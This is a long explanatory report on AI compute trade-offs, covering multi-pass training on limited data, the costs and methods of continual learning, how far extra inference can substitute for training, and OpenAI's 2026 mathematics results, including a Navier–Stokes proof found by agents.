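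Min looked for settings that would make more passes worthwhile. On a pool of 1 billion tokens, smaller batches raised the best number of passes for a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 8 to 20. Rearranging the documents into new sequences before each pass and changing how the model stores its vocabulary raised it to 32. For a model a tenth of the size, the best number rose from 40 to 240.

These gains require time as well as compute. Smaller batches mean more updates, and each update must wait for the one before. Min extrapolates that training a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of unique text could take more than 20 years to get close to its best result. Extra chips can shorten each update only so much, so a developer with plenty of compute could still be unable to use it to get these gains.

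According to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), strong weight decay reduces a fitted measure of overfitting by about 70 percent but makes the loss worse at every compute budget when a model sees each token once. Developers with enough fresh text have therefore had little reason to use it. The benefit of the regularisation method in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) grew with model size, which is encouraging for larger systems.

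Compute can also be used to produce new training text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, started with 200 million tokens from the web and had a language model rewrite each document up to 32 times. Training on both the originals and the rewrites improved data efficiency by a factor of 1.48. The factor rose to 1.80 when they instead split each document into pieces and inserted the model's explanations of how each piece leads to the next. But the model that wrote the additions, Llama 3.1 8B, had been trained on far more than 200 million tokens. The researchers expect the method to work with a model trained only on the original web text, but they haven't shown this.

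| Experiment | Unique tokens | How it used extra compute | Gain in data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 2025 | 200 million | One large model with strong weight decay | 2.1 times |
| Kim and colleagues, 2025 | 200 million | Five such models averaged | 3.75 times |
| Kim and colleagues, 2026 | 200 million | Additions by an outside model | 1.8 times |
| Mandal and colleagues | 100 million | Eight models averaged, 256 passes in total | 10 times |
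| Mandal and colleagues | 100 million | Linked copies, 960 passes in total | 12.9 times |

The gains are measured against different baselines, so the rows don't show which method is best. For instance, the baseline in the 2026 experiment by Kim and colleagues is a model already trained with tuned weight decay and repeated passes over the data.

None of these experiments used nearly as much compute per word as a brain does. The 960 passes by Mandal and colleagues took about 1e13 FLOP per unique token, nearly twice as much as the example model's training but 500 times less than the 5e15 estimated for the brain. The last step nearly quadrupled the compute but raised the gain in data efficiency only from 12 to 12.9. If every further quadrupling helped by the same proportion, matching the brain's compute per word would bring the gain to about 18. Much larger gains may appear between 1e13 and 5e15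 FLOP, and larger models might beat this crude extrapolation, but it would have to be by a factor of thousands.

### Gwern's hypothesis

Gwern suggests that size and training method together might produce such a jump, but rates the hypothesis as unlikely. On this hypothesis, the brain is an enormous network that makes very large updates as it learns from a small, varied and heavily filtered set of experiences. These updates keep pushing it away from solutions that rely on memorising until it finds one that captures the general rule, a process Gwern calls "catapulting". The huge number of parameters makes that solution easier to reach.

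The idea builds on a phenomenon called grokking. When researchers train a small network on arithmetic problems, it may first memorise the answers and fail on new problems. If they continue training long after that, the network sometimes finds a general method and begins to solve new problems too. Weight decay, which penalises large parameters, makes this more likely because memorising takes larger parameters than the general method does.

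A learner like this would perform badly for a long time and remember few details. Gwern thinks this could explain why people forget most of their childhood and know much less than language models. It could also explain why small changes to an image that fool artificial networks rarely fool people. These facts were known before Gwern proposed the explanation, so they support it less than a successful prediction would. Gwern proposes testing the explanation by training models with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps, with update sizes that rise and fall in cycles.

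Such a test would need a modest amount of compute. One pass over 200 million words with 1e14 parameters takes about 1.2e23 FLOP, less than half of what it took to train GPT-3. Using 100 billion tokens to represent sensory input as well would take 6e25 FLOP, half as much as the example model. The model would need a great deal of memory. If training needs many small steps in sequence, as Gwern expects, large clusters of chips would not speed it up much.

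Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support parts of the idea. Very large models can learn from little text if something stops them from memorising it, and Mandal and colleagues found that cycles of large and small updates helped. But Kim and colleagues relied mainly on weight decay, which Gwern thinks is probably not enough. They saw smooth improvement with no sudden leap. Their models were also tens of thousands of times smaller than the brain-sized networks Gwern has in mind, so the hypothesis remains largely untested.

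### Comparisons on equal terms

Gwern also finds it puzzling that networks need far more data than people overall, yet seem to learn about as efficiently in narrow tests where both start from a similar position. In one such test, researchers raised newborn chicks in virtual-reality chambers and trained networks on simulated views from the same chambers. The networks learned to recognise objects from new angles, as the chicks did.

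Other tests keep people from using what they already know. Rachit Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players couldn't tell a ladder from a monster by looking. People took more than twenty minutes to finish this version, compared with under two for the original. In a third kind of test, both people and models have prior knowledge. A language model that wasn't trained on a particular language can learn to translate it to some extent from a grammar book.

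These results suggest that much of people's speed comes from what they already know. They are weaker evidence about how people acquired that knowledge. Recognising an object from a new angle is a small part of what a chick learns, and a much smaller part of what a person learns. Gwern also compares the number of games DeepMind's AlphaZero played against itself with the number human professionals have ever played. That is a fair comparison with human culture, but a single player becomes a professional after a tiny fraction of that many games.

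The fairest way to compare general learning in models and people is to train a model on about as much language as a child encounters. BabyLM, a research competition, limits entrants to 100 million words, roughly what a child has encountered by age 13. Presenting the text in order of difficulty has brought little improvement in the competition. The best ensemble from Mandal and colleagues, trained on a similar amount of text, answered 49 percent of the questions in ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of primary-school science on which guessing gives about 25 percent. The comparison is still uneven, because a 13-year-old has also had a body, senses and teachers. But it shows that current methods fall far short of a child's understanding when limited to the same number of words, even with hundreds of passes over the text.

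The grammar-book result shows that a trained model can learn quickly from a few examples. But its parameters don't change while it reads the book, and once the book is no longer in its input, it can't translate the language any better than before. A person who studied the same book would remember at least some of it.

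## What it costs to keep learning during use

A person's brain keeps changing throughout life, so there is no point at which its training ends and its use begins. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a morning commute. The commute is a test because the commuter wants to get to work that day, and training because the experience helps with later commutes.

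Most deployed models have fixed weights instead, so a developer can test one set of weights and serve it to everyone. Such a model can learn from its current input (in-context learning), as with the grammar book, but keeps nothing afterwards. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) compare this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones.

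The difference matters most for jobs that people learn over months. A new engineer gradually finds out how a company's code fits together, which shortcuts have failed before and what colleagues want. At 100,000 tokens per hour of work, a working year comes to 200 million tokens. A million-token input would hold only the last ten hours of work. The model would have to summarise everything older in notes, learn it in its weights or lose it. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a forum post by Yarrow, lists continual learning (lasting learning during use) among the problems that must be solved before human-level AI is possible.

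### Updates, replay and practice

By the 2N and 6N rules, updating the weights once on every new token makes a model three times as expensive to run.

A single update is often not enough, because training on new text can make a model worse at things it could do before. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. A network uses the same parameters for many purposes, so a change that helps with one can harm another. A common remedy is replay, or mixing old text with the new. If a model trains on ten old tokens with each new one, the eleven tokens take 66N FLOP, or 33 times the compute of running the model on the new token alone.

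Brains seem to use replay too. Behrouz and colleagues describe how the hippocampus, a brain region essential for new memories, repeats recent patterns of activity, which helps move those memories into the cortex.

Learning by practice takes far more compute. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating an attempt takes 2N FLOP per token. Training on it takes another 6N, because the model has to process the attempt again after it has been scored. Generating a thousand attempts and training on them therefore takes 4,000 times as much compute as generating one.

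| What the model does | FLOP per token | Compared with running |
|---|---|---|
| Processes a token | 2N | 1 |
| Updates its weights on each token | 6N | 3 times |
| Also studies ten old tokens | 11 × 6N | 33 times |
| Attempts a task 1,000 times and trains on every attempt | 1,000 × (2N + 6N) | 4,000 times |

Suppose the example model practises a task that takes an engineer an hour. One attempt uses 100,000 tokens and 2e17 FLOP. Making a thousand attempts and training on all of them uses 8e20 FLOP, as much as one copy uses in three months of continuous work. Making the same thousand attempts but training on only the best quarter would still take 1,750 times the compute of one attempt.

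The model needs many attempts partly because it has to find a good answer before it can learn from it. *The data black hole at the center of AI* points out that this requires some chance of success from the start. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries on average has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand tries. A student, by contrast, may practise a textbook problem only once or twice. A firm teaching a model its own procedures can't spread the cost of a thousand attempts the way a developer can, over every customer who needs the skill.

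By comparison, a single update takes very little compute. Updating the example model once on every token of a year's engineering work would take 1.2e21 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the compute that trained it. Learning takes far more when the model repeatedly rehearses old material, and Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) warn in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that the amount to rehearse grows with experience. If the example model restudied all its work so far at the end of each working day, with 250 working days a year, learning would take nearly 380 times as much compute as the work itself in the first year and more than 1,100 times as much in the second.

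### Costs that FLOP leave out

Training a model takes much more memory than running it. At one byte per parameter, the example model needs 1 terabyte to store, which fits on 13 H100s. During training, the chips must also store a gradient for each parameter, which gives the direction and size of the correction. They also store the optimiser state, which includes running averages of past gradients. A common setup uses 16 bytes per parameter in total, so the example model would need 16 terabytes, or the memory of 200 H100s. The intermediate results needed for the backward pass take additional memory.

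Giving each user separate weights also prevents the provider from processing many users' tokens each time the chips read the weights. The chips have to read a full terabyte for each token they produce for one person. Thirteen H100s, each reading about 3.35e12 bytes per second, could produce roughly 40 tokens per second for that person while using less than 1 percent of their peak arithmetic speed. This loss can easily outweigh the factor of 3 for the updates.

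Small add-on weights reduce both problems. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a correction to them. For a table of 16,000 × 16,000 weights, the correction is the product of two narrow tables, each with 16,000 × 16 numbers. Together these have 0.2 percent as many parameters as the original. At that ratio, the example model's add-on would have 2 billion parameters and take up about 4 gigabytes per user. Training it would require about 32 gigabytes for the add-on, its gradients and its optimiser state. All users would still share the terabyte of frozen original weights.

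LoRA also saves some compute, because half of the backward pass calculates corrections to the weights, and LoRA skips this for the weights it freezes. This reduces a training step from 6N to about 4N FLOP, which lowers the factors of 3, 33 and 4,000 to about 2, 22 and 3,000.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to learning during use is the loss of certification, not memory or compute. After release, a model accumulates benchmark results, security reviews, integration tests and sometimes outside approval, all for one exact set of weights. Confining the learning to a small add-on doesn't avoid the problem, because the add-on can change behaviour that the tests covered. A company with a million separately trained copies would need to check them automatically.

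### How much models forget

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a model with 4 billion parameters 20 invented facts, one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. When they trained the model on the same statement of each fact in two formats, it later answered only 1 percent of questions about the first 19 facts. When they used 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, it answered 46 percent.

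In a separate test, the researchers taught a model one fact and then ten more. Using varied examples for the ten later facts raised the share of correct answers about the first fact by about 38 percentage points, while the way they had taught the first fact had no clear effect. A model can therefore forget something it learned well if it is later taught other facts without varied examples.

The model retained much of what it seemed to forget. When the repeatedly drilled model could no longer answer any question about a fact, it still typically kept 69 percent of the increase in probability that training had given to a plain statement of that fact. Later training seems to have disrupted the use of this knowledge more than its storage, so restoring access to a fact may take less compute than teaching it again.

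LoRA alone does not prevent forgetting. Lin and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 1,000 trivia facts. Its score on other questions fell by 89 percent when they updated all the weights and by 71 percent when they used LoRA. Forgetting may be worse in larger language models, according to evidence cited in *CLaaS* (2026).

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Lin and colleagues' own method reduced the loss to 11 percent. They replaced one of the network's layers with a memory of a million slots, and each token uses only a few of them. To teach a fact, they changed about 500 slots that the fact used heavily and ordinary text used rarely, so the new knowledge interfered less with the old.

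The total compute was small, about 3e16 FLOP by the 6ND rule, but the method depended on repetition. Each fact came in 64 paraphrases, which filled about 4,100 token positions. Learning a 20-token statement this way takes roughly 600 times the compute of reading it once. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added a similar memory to an existing model with half a billion parameters in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*. They used consumer hardware and reported minimal forgetting, so a developer may not have to train a new model to use this method.

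A model can also write its own training material. In Zweiger, Pari and colleagues' *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model reads a passage, lists statements that follow from it and uses the list to train a LoRA add-on. Reinforcement learning then rewards the lists that lead to better answers. Tested without the passage, the original model answered 32.7 percent of questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised this to 33.5 percent, and adding the model's lists raised it to 47.0 percent.

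When Zweiger and colleagues taught a model passages one after another, its performance on the earlier ones gradually declined. The method is also slow to develop, because scoring each list requires training and testing a model, which took 30 to 45 seconds. They used a small model and short passages, and ran two rounds of 50 passages with five lists per passage. Those 500 trials would take four to six hours if run one at a time.

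Self-distillation trains a model's weights to reproduce what the model can do with help in its context. One copy is given a worked answer, another tries the problem without it, and training moves the second copy's predictions toward those of the first. Because the model trains on answers it wrote itself, its behaviour changes less than when it trains on an expert's text. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used this method to train one model on three skills in turn, and the model kept the earlier skills, which it lost under ordinary training. The method needs at least 10N FLOP per token: 2N for one copy to write the answer, 2N for the other to evaluate it, and 6N for the training step.

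Results from other tests are more mixed. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) also found that a model forgot less when it trained on its own attempts than on answers from the copy with extra information. But *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) calls self-distillation "powerful yet fragile". *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested a modified version on facts that had changed on Wikipedia, and the model's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. A method that protects old skills may therefore still handle corrections badly.

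Test-time training updates a model while it reads. In Tandon and colleagues' version, the model predicts each token of a long document and, after every 1,000 tokens, adjusts some of the weights in the last quarter of its layers. Other weights in those layers stay fixed to protect earlier knowledge. These limited updates add at most about N FLOP per token, so reading takes roughly 1.5 times the usual compute, instead of the 3 times that updating every layer would take. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) also avoids full updates, because they would take a lot of compute and prevent the chips from processing many tokens in parallel.

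Tandon and colleagues used about 3e21 FLOP to train a 3-billion-parameter model on 164 billion tokens so that it could keep updating its weights during use. On inputs of 128,000 tokens, it ran 2.7 times faster than a standard model, because its attention covered only the most recent 8,000 tokens, and it predicted text slightly better. Preparing the weights for later updates made the original training 3.4 times slower on short texts. The model also lost details, finding a number hidden in 128,000 tokens only 5 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the standard model. Each document started from the same initial weights, so the experiment tested longer memory, not learning that accumulates over months.

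Behrouz and colleagues instead give parts of the network different update speeds. The fast parts adapt to the current text and soon forget it, while the slow parts change less often and keep knowledge longer. When the fast parts lose information, the network can partly recover it from the slow parts. They converted Llama 3 models to this design by training them on another 15 billion tokens, which takes about 7e20 FLOP for the 8-billion-parameter version.

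They then gave the models material on two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, and asked for translations into English. An ordinary model using in-context learning did much worse than when it studied each language separately. The version with three additional update speeds came close to the results the ordinary model got from studying the languages separately. But two languages are a short sequence compared with months of varied work.

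One of the newest methods updates a model's weights without gradients. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a November 2026 paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues. A 27-billion-parameter model examined its failures on maths problems, found an internal pattern that distinguished finished answers from those that ran out of tokens, and edited its own weights to weaken that pattern. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. This method avoids the memory needed for gradients, but the edit corrected a tendency to run out of tokens and did not add knowledge.

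Commercial use of continual learning has begun in narrower systems. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a feature from the company MVTec that lets machine-vision software for industrial inspection adapt as production conditions change. Such software has far fewer unrelated skills to lose than a general assistant does.

### Whether notes are enough

For many jobs, a model may not need to change its weights. It could instead keep notes, search old files and read what it needs before each task. Reading 10,000 tokens of notes before a task that takes 100,000 tokens adds only about 10 percent to the compute. The provider can also keep using one tested set of weights for everyone, and a person can inspect the notes and correct mistakes.

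Experiments with facts support this approach. When O'Neill and colleagues put the relevant fact in the prompt, their unmodified model answered 91 percent of questions correctly, compared with 46 percent when facts were stored in the weights. They marked the prompt-based answers more leniently, but the difference is still large. Notes can also improve multi-step work. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* gave a 32-billion-parameter model a playbook of lessons from earlier attempts at using an email program, and its success rate on three-step tasks rose from 32.4 to 46.5 percent. *Learning on the Job* (2026) takes the same approach with agents that store instructions and experience from feedback while their weights stay fixed.

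Keeping everything in the input would be much less practical than keeping notes. For a model 16,000 wide with ordinary attention, an input of about 400,000 tokens adds as much compute per token as the backward pass of a weight update. With a year's 200 million tokens in the input, each new token would take about 1,000 times the usual compute. More efficient forms of attention can lower these figures, but a model that works for months will probably have to summarise, and it can't always predict which details will matter.

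People who think weight updates are necessary argue that some skills can't be written down. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously. They believe that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent's approximations always need updating. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", though none of the language-model experiments above has cured it yet.

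The best evidence for this side comes from tasks where the model had to learn a pattern. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods on an 8-billion-parameter model, with equal compute budgets within each test. One method that rewrote the model's instructions raised its score on financial questions by almost 40 points, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the model moved on to biology. In another test, the model read company filings year by year and predicted whether the share price would rise. Rewritten instructions and playbooks did poorly on later years, while self-distillation reached about 62 percent accuracy on them.

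Zweiger and colleagues found an even larger difference on visual puzzles. A model with 1 billion parameters solved none of them from examples in its input, but 72.5 percent of its attempts succeeded after it had learned to choose its own training examples and settings. They tested only eight puzzles, chosen because weight updates could solve them, so the result shows that updates can help but not how often they do.

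These results suggest that notes work well for facts and procedures that people can state, and that weight updates help more with patterns that are hard to describe. However, most of the evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models are better at using what they read, so notes may help them more. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* warns that the methods may compare differently on larger models or on models that reason at length.

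Developers can also train a shared model in advance. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that this can work for common tasks but not for jobs that bring unfamiliar problems every day, such as software engineering. He expects demand for human software engineers to be higher in 2028 than in 2026. For the harder jobs, he says, AI companies plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers find a more efficient way to learn.

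Even when both approaches work, which one takes less compute depends on how often the knowledge is needed. Suppose the example model learns 10,000 tokens of notes from 24 rewritten versions and studies ten old tokens with each new one. This takes 24 × 33, or about 800, times the compute of reading the notes once. If a firm needs the notes twice a day, the update starts saving compute only after about 400 days, or longer if the provider stores the results of reading them. If a provider's customers need the same knowledge thousands of times a day, the update starts saving compute within hours.

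## How far extra inference can stand in for training

The choice between updating a model's weights and having it reread notes is one example of a broader trade-off between training and inference. A developer can use extra compute once, to train a better model, or at every use, by having a weaker model do more work on each answer. The more that extra inference can replace training, the less an estimate of training compute helps predict what a system will be able to do.

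The simplest kind of extra work is longer reasoning. A forward pass does a fixed amount of computation, but a model can write down an intermediate result and use it in later passes. If the example model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 100-token answer, it uses about 100 times as much compute as it would for the answer alone.

A model can also make many attempts, provided that something can pick out a correct one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, known as pass@k, is:

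pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves half the problems in a test 10 percent of the time and never solves the others. Its average success rate is 5 percent, from which the formula predicts a score of 99 percent after 100 attempts. The true score would be 50 percent, because extra attempts don't help with the problems it never solves.

Search applies extra inference to unfinished attempts. A Go program, for example, examines possible moves and replies, spending most of its computation on the promising ones. In a team of agents, several copies of a model try different strategies and exchange messages. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, a team of Claude agents scored 90.2 percent higher than a single agent on Anthropic's own research test while using 3.75 times as many tokens. Epoch AI attributes many such improvements to the additional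 tokens, so a team is largely another way to use more inference.

### Training a smaller model for longer

The exchange also works in the other direction, because more training text can make up for a smaller model, up to a limit given by the Chinchilla scaling law. At the best balance of model size and data, the penalty for too few parameters is 0.82 times the penalty for too little data. Shrinking the model raises the parameter penalty, so the data penalty has to fall by the same amount to keep the loss unchanged.

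| Size relative to the best balance | Training tokens | Training compute | Tokens if the example model shrinks this much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.4 times | 1.2 times | 48 trillion |
| A quarter | 12 times | 2.9 times | 230 trillion |
| An eighth | 810 times | 100 times | 16,000 trillion |
| Less than about a tenth | no amount is enough | | |

Halving the example model's size would add 2.5e25 FLOP to its training and save 1e12 FLOP on every token it later processes. The savings would equal the added training compute after 25 trillion tokens, or 250 days for a company that generates 100 billion tokens a day. Shrinking the model to an eighth of its size would require far more training text than anyone has.

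Developers have been moving in this direction. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Ruiloba Portilla (2026) found that models have been shrinking by about 42 percent a year relative to the size the Chinchilla rule recommends.

Planning for many attempts strengthens the case for small models. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fixed the inference compute for each token served, so that, for example, a 70-billion-parameter model could make one attempt and a 7-billion-parameter model ten. They fitted a scaling law to 106 models and found that the best model was much smaller than the Chinchilla rule recommends and trained on far more text. Models they then trained this way outperformed the Chinchilla-sized ones. But all their models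 had fewer than 1 billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. Their pass@k results also apply only where somebody can recognise the correct attempt.

### Measured exchange rates

In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI studied several ways to reduce either training or inference compute by increasing the other. As a rule of thumb, they expected each technique to reduce one by about one order of magnitude while increasing the other by somewhat more than one. Their estimates vary with the task.

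| Kind of task | Extra compute | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 1 to 2 orders of inference | about 1 order of training |
| Tasks with a chain of steps or easier parts | 2 to 3 orders of inference | about 2 orders of training |
| Tasks whose answers are cheap to check | 5 to 6 orders of inference | 3 to 4 orders of training |
| Most tasks, in the other direction | 1 to 2 orders of training | at least 1 order of inference |

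The third row depends on automatic checking. A model that writes code can generate a million solutions and keep one that passes the tests. When checking takes so many resources that the model may submit only a few of its attempts, extra inference can replace much less training compute, 1 order of magnitude in exchange for 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference compute.

Combining techniques saves less than the sum of their individual savings, because the techniques often work in the same way. Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations to save at most 2 to 3 orders of magnitude.

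In a later comparison of models that reason at length, Ruiloba Portilla grouped published test results by training compute and averaged the ten best in each range of token use. On GPQA-diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, models trained with 1e25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70 percent, while models trained with 1e24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. That is about 14 times as many, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, though Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4.

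Tokens aren't a direct measure of compute, since the model with less training is probably smaller. The Chinchilla rule allows a rough conversion.

1. The token counts appear to cover the whole test, which has 198 questions. If the models answered each question once, they used about 560 and 8,100 tokens per question.
2. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a 1e25 model has about 290 billion parameters and a 1e24 model about 91 billion.
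3. The larger model therefore uses about 3.3e14 FLOP per question and the smaller one 1.5e15, or 4.5 times as much.
4. Training the smaller model saves 9e24 FLOP. It loses about 1.15e15 on each question, so it uses less compute in total until it has answered about 8 billion of them.

On these assumptions, the smaller model is the better choice for a research project but may not be for a popular product. The numbers are rough because developers of closed models rarely disclose their training compute and the two groups contain models made with different methods.

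Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) uses a rule of thumb that increasing inference compute by one order of magnitude improves performance as much as increasing pre-training compute by 0.7 orders of magnitude. At that rate, a model trained with 1e24 FLOP and given 10,000 times more inference would perform like one trained with about 6e26 FLOP. Such a large extrapolation works only if the model can make use of all the extra tokens.

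### Where the exchange stops

Extra inference often can't stand in for training. Ruiloba Portilla found that models from every period stopped gaining much beyond some number of tokens, although newer models could generally use more tokens before their scores levelled off. Forethought similarly says that with the techniques available in early 2025, most of a 100,000-fold increase in GPT-4's inference might have been wasted.

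Better methods can raise this ceiling. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 kept improving on a set of visual puzzles while using up to 10,000 times as much compute as the smaller o1-mini. This could be inefficient. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord told 80,000 Hours that o3 wrote as much text as the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* while working on a puzzle that takes a child a couple of minutes.

A model also can't usually work out by reasoning a fact it never learned, though it may be able to look it up. Villalobos and Atkinson excluded tasks that depend on specific facts or very concrete skills, such as knowing which words rhyme.

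Smaller models may also gain less from extra reasoning on difficult work. OpenAI released two open models on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model scored higher at every token budget that Ruiloba Portilla compared. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each extra token raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, a test of customer service, the smaller model gained more. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but the results fit the idea that a model needs some minimum ability before extra reasoning helps.

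In some tasks, training can't replace inference either. Villalobos and Atkinson trained programs of different sizes to play the board game Hex and varied how far each searched ahead. Beyond a certain level, training alone no longer improved play, and the programs had to search more to improve further. As they approached perfect play, training and search could no longer substitute for each other.

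### Ord's argument about reinforcement learning

Developers teach models to reason at length mainly through reinforcement learning (RL). Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that most of the resulting gains come from the longer reasoning. In one early reasoning model, RL modestly improved the score at a fixed reasoning length. It also let the model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, which improved the score much more.

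Ord compared two curves that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Both curves show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American secondary-school students.

1. With 100 times more inference, the score rose from about 20 to 80 percent.
2. With 100 times more RL, it rose from about 33 to 66 percent. The curve was about half as steep.
3. At that slope, RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude for the same improvement. Going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times more RL.

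A later OpenAI chart fits this estimate. It shows the score rising from about 26 to 88 percent as RL compute grew 10,000-fold between early o1 training and o3.

At first, developers could still scale up RL with little extra compute, because RL used so little to begin with. If RL uses 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase in RL raises total training compute only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training amount. Once RL and pre-training use equal amounts, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point in July 2025.

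Ord estimated that matching the gain from one GPT generation to the next would take a million times more compute for reinforcement learning (RL). Each generation took about 100 times more pre-training compute than the last, which he equates to 1,000 times more inference, or three orders of magnitude. By his estimate, RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, so three becomes six, or a factor of a million. He concluded that further progress from compute would have to come mostly from inference, which users pay for each time they use the model.

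The exchange of 100 for 10,000 applies only to a model that has already learned to reason at length. Giving a model without that training 100 times more tokens would not have the same effect, and Ord agrees that the extra tokens are useful because of RL.

Epoch AI's February reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), accepts that gains from RL come largely with longer reasoning, but adds that RL has also made possible some tasks that no amount of inference had achieved before. It mainly objects that the data behind the figure of 10,000 are thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, and the curves have few points. Better RL methods can also change the slope. In one much smaller experiment, a newer algorithm produced a curve more than twice as steep as an older one did.

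The reply also disputes that the cost of inference will stay high. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Because GPT-5.2 has a higher price per token, the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, equivalent to fivefold a year. Epoch AI very roughly estimated the general trend at 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

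Epoch AI estimated a faster decline, about 13-fold a year, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026). Ruiloba Portilla got a median of 73-fold for the cost of running a broad set of tests, but 27-fold when he weighted the trends by their precision and left out an outlier. Earlier estimates listed in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold. Some of the decline may be specific to benchmarks, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do particularly well on them.

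Falling costs are a good reason to doubt that any given ability will stay expensive. They don't help much with the newest abilities, since a developer who wants an ability as soon as it is possible has to pay the initial price. The 10,000-fold figure is best treated as describing two OpenAI models on one kind of mathematics test.

### The mathematics results of 2026

The most impressive results of extra inference come from mathematics. On September 8, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This resolved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. They wrote about 130 billion tokens,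 which would take one person more than 1,200 years to say aloud.

If the internal model used as much compute per token as the example model, writing those tokens took 2.6e23 FLOP, about 1/460 of the example model's training compute. That figure excludes the compute the agents used for reading, but running the model probably still took much less compute than training it. Forethought explains that this is common when a developer wants only one answer, because a model can write trillions of tokens before they add noticeably to its lifetime compute.

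The cost was also modest for such a result. OpenAI executives put it in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Easier problems cost far less. In the summer, OpenAI used an internal version of its Astra model to solve ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade. It reported spending less than $2,000 on each, at the token prices of an existing model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't disclose how many other problems it spent that much on and failed to solve.

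Training accounts for a large part of the Navier–Stokes result. OpenAI had been training the internal model since August 28 and describes it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The company began the project partly because of that sudden improvement and switched the agents to a further-trained version while they were working. Nobody has reported giving an older model the same problem and the same number of tokens, so the contributions of training and inference can't be separated precisely.

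For answers that are easy to check, increasing inference compute by 5 to 6 orders of magnitude can replace 3 to 4 orders of magnitude of training compute, or roughly 1.5 orders of inference for each order of training. At that rate, a model trained with a tenth of the compute might have needed about 30 times as many tokens, or 4 trillion, to find the proof. Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens, the total for all the problems OpenAI attempted, would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same price per token, 4 trillion would cost about $200 million. But no one has measured this tradeoff on problems this hard, and a weaker model might never find the proof.

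OpenAI's researchers also contributed. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the question. When about 100 agents solved a related problem on frictionless fluids in roughly 50 hours, the researchers passed the solution to the other agents and moved more agents to Navier–Stokes. They also had Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, collect the best ideas from each group, and gave those ideas to the other groups.

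The agents could also draw on earlier mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built solutions with infinite speeds by combining an endless series of well-behaved layers. Their method required an outside force that was not smooth, and the remaining step was to remove that defect.

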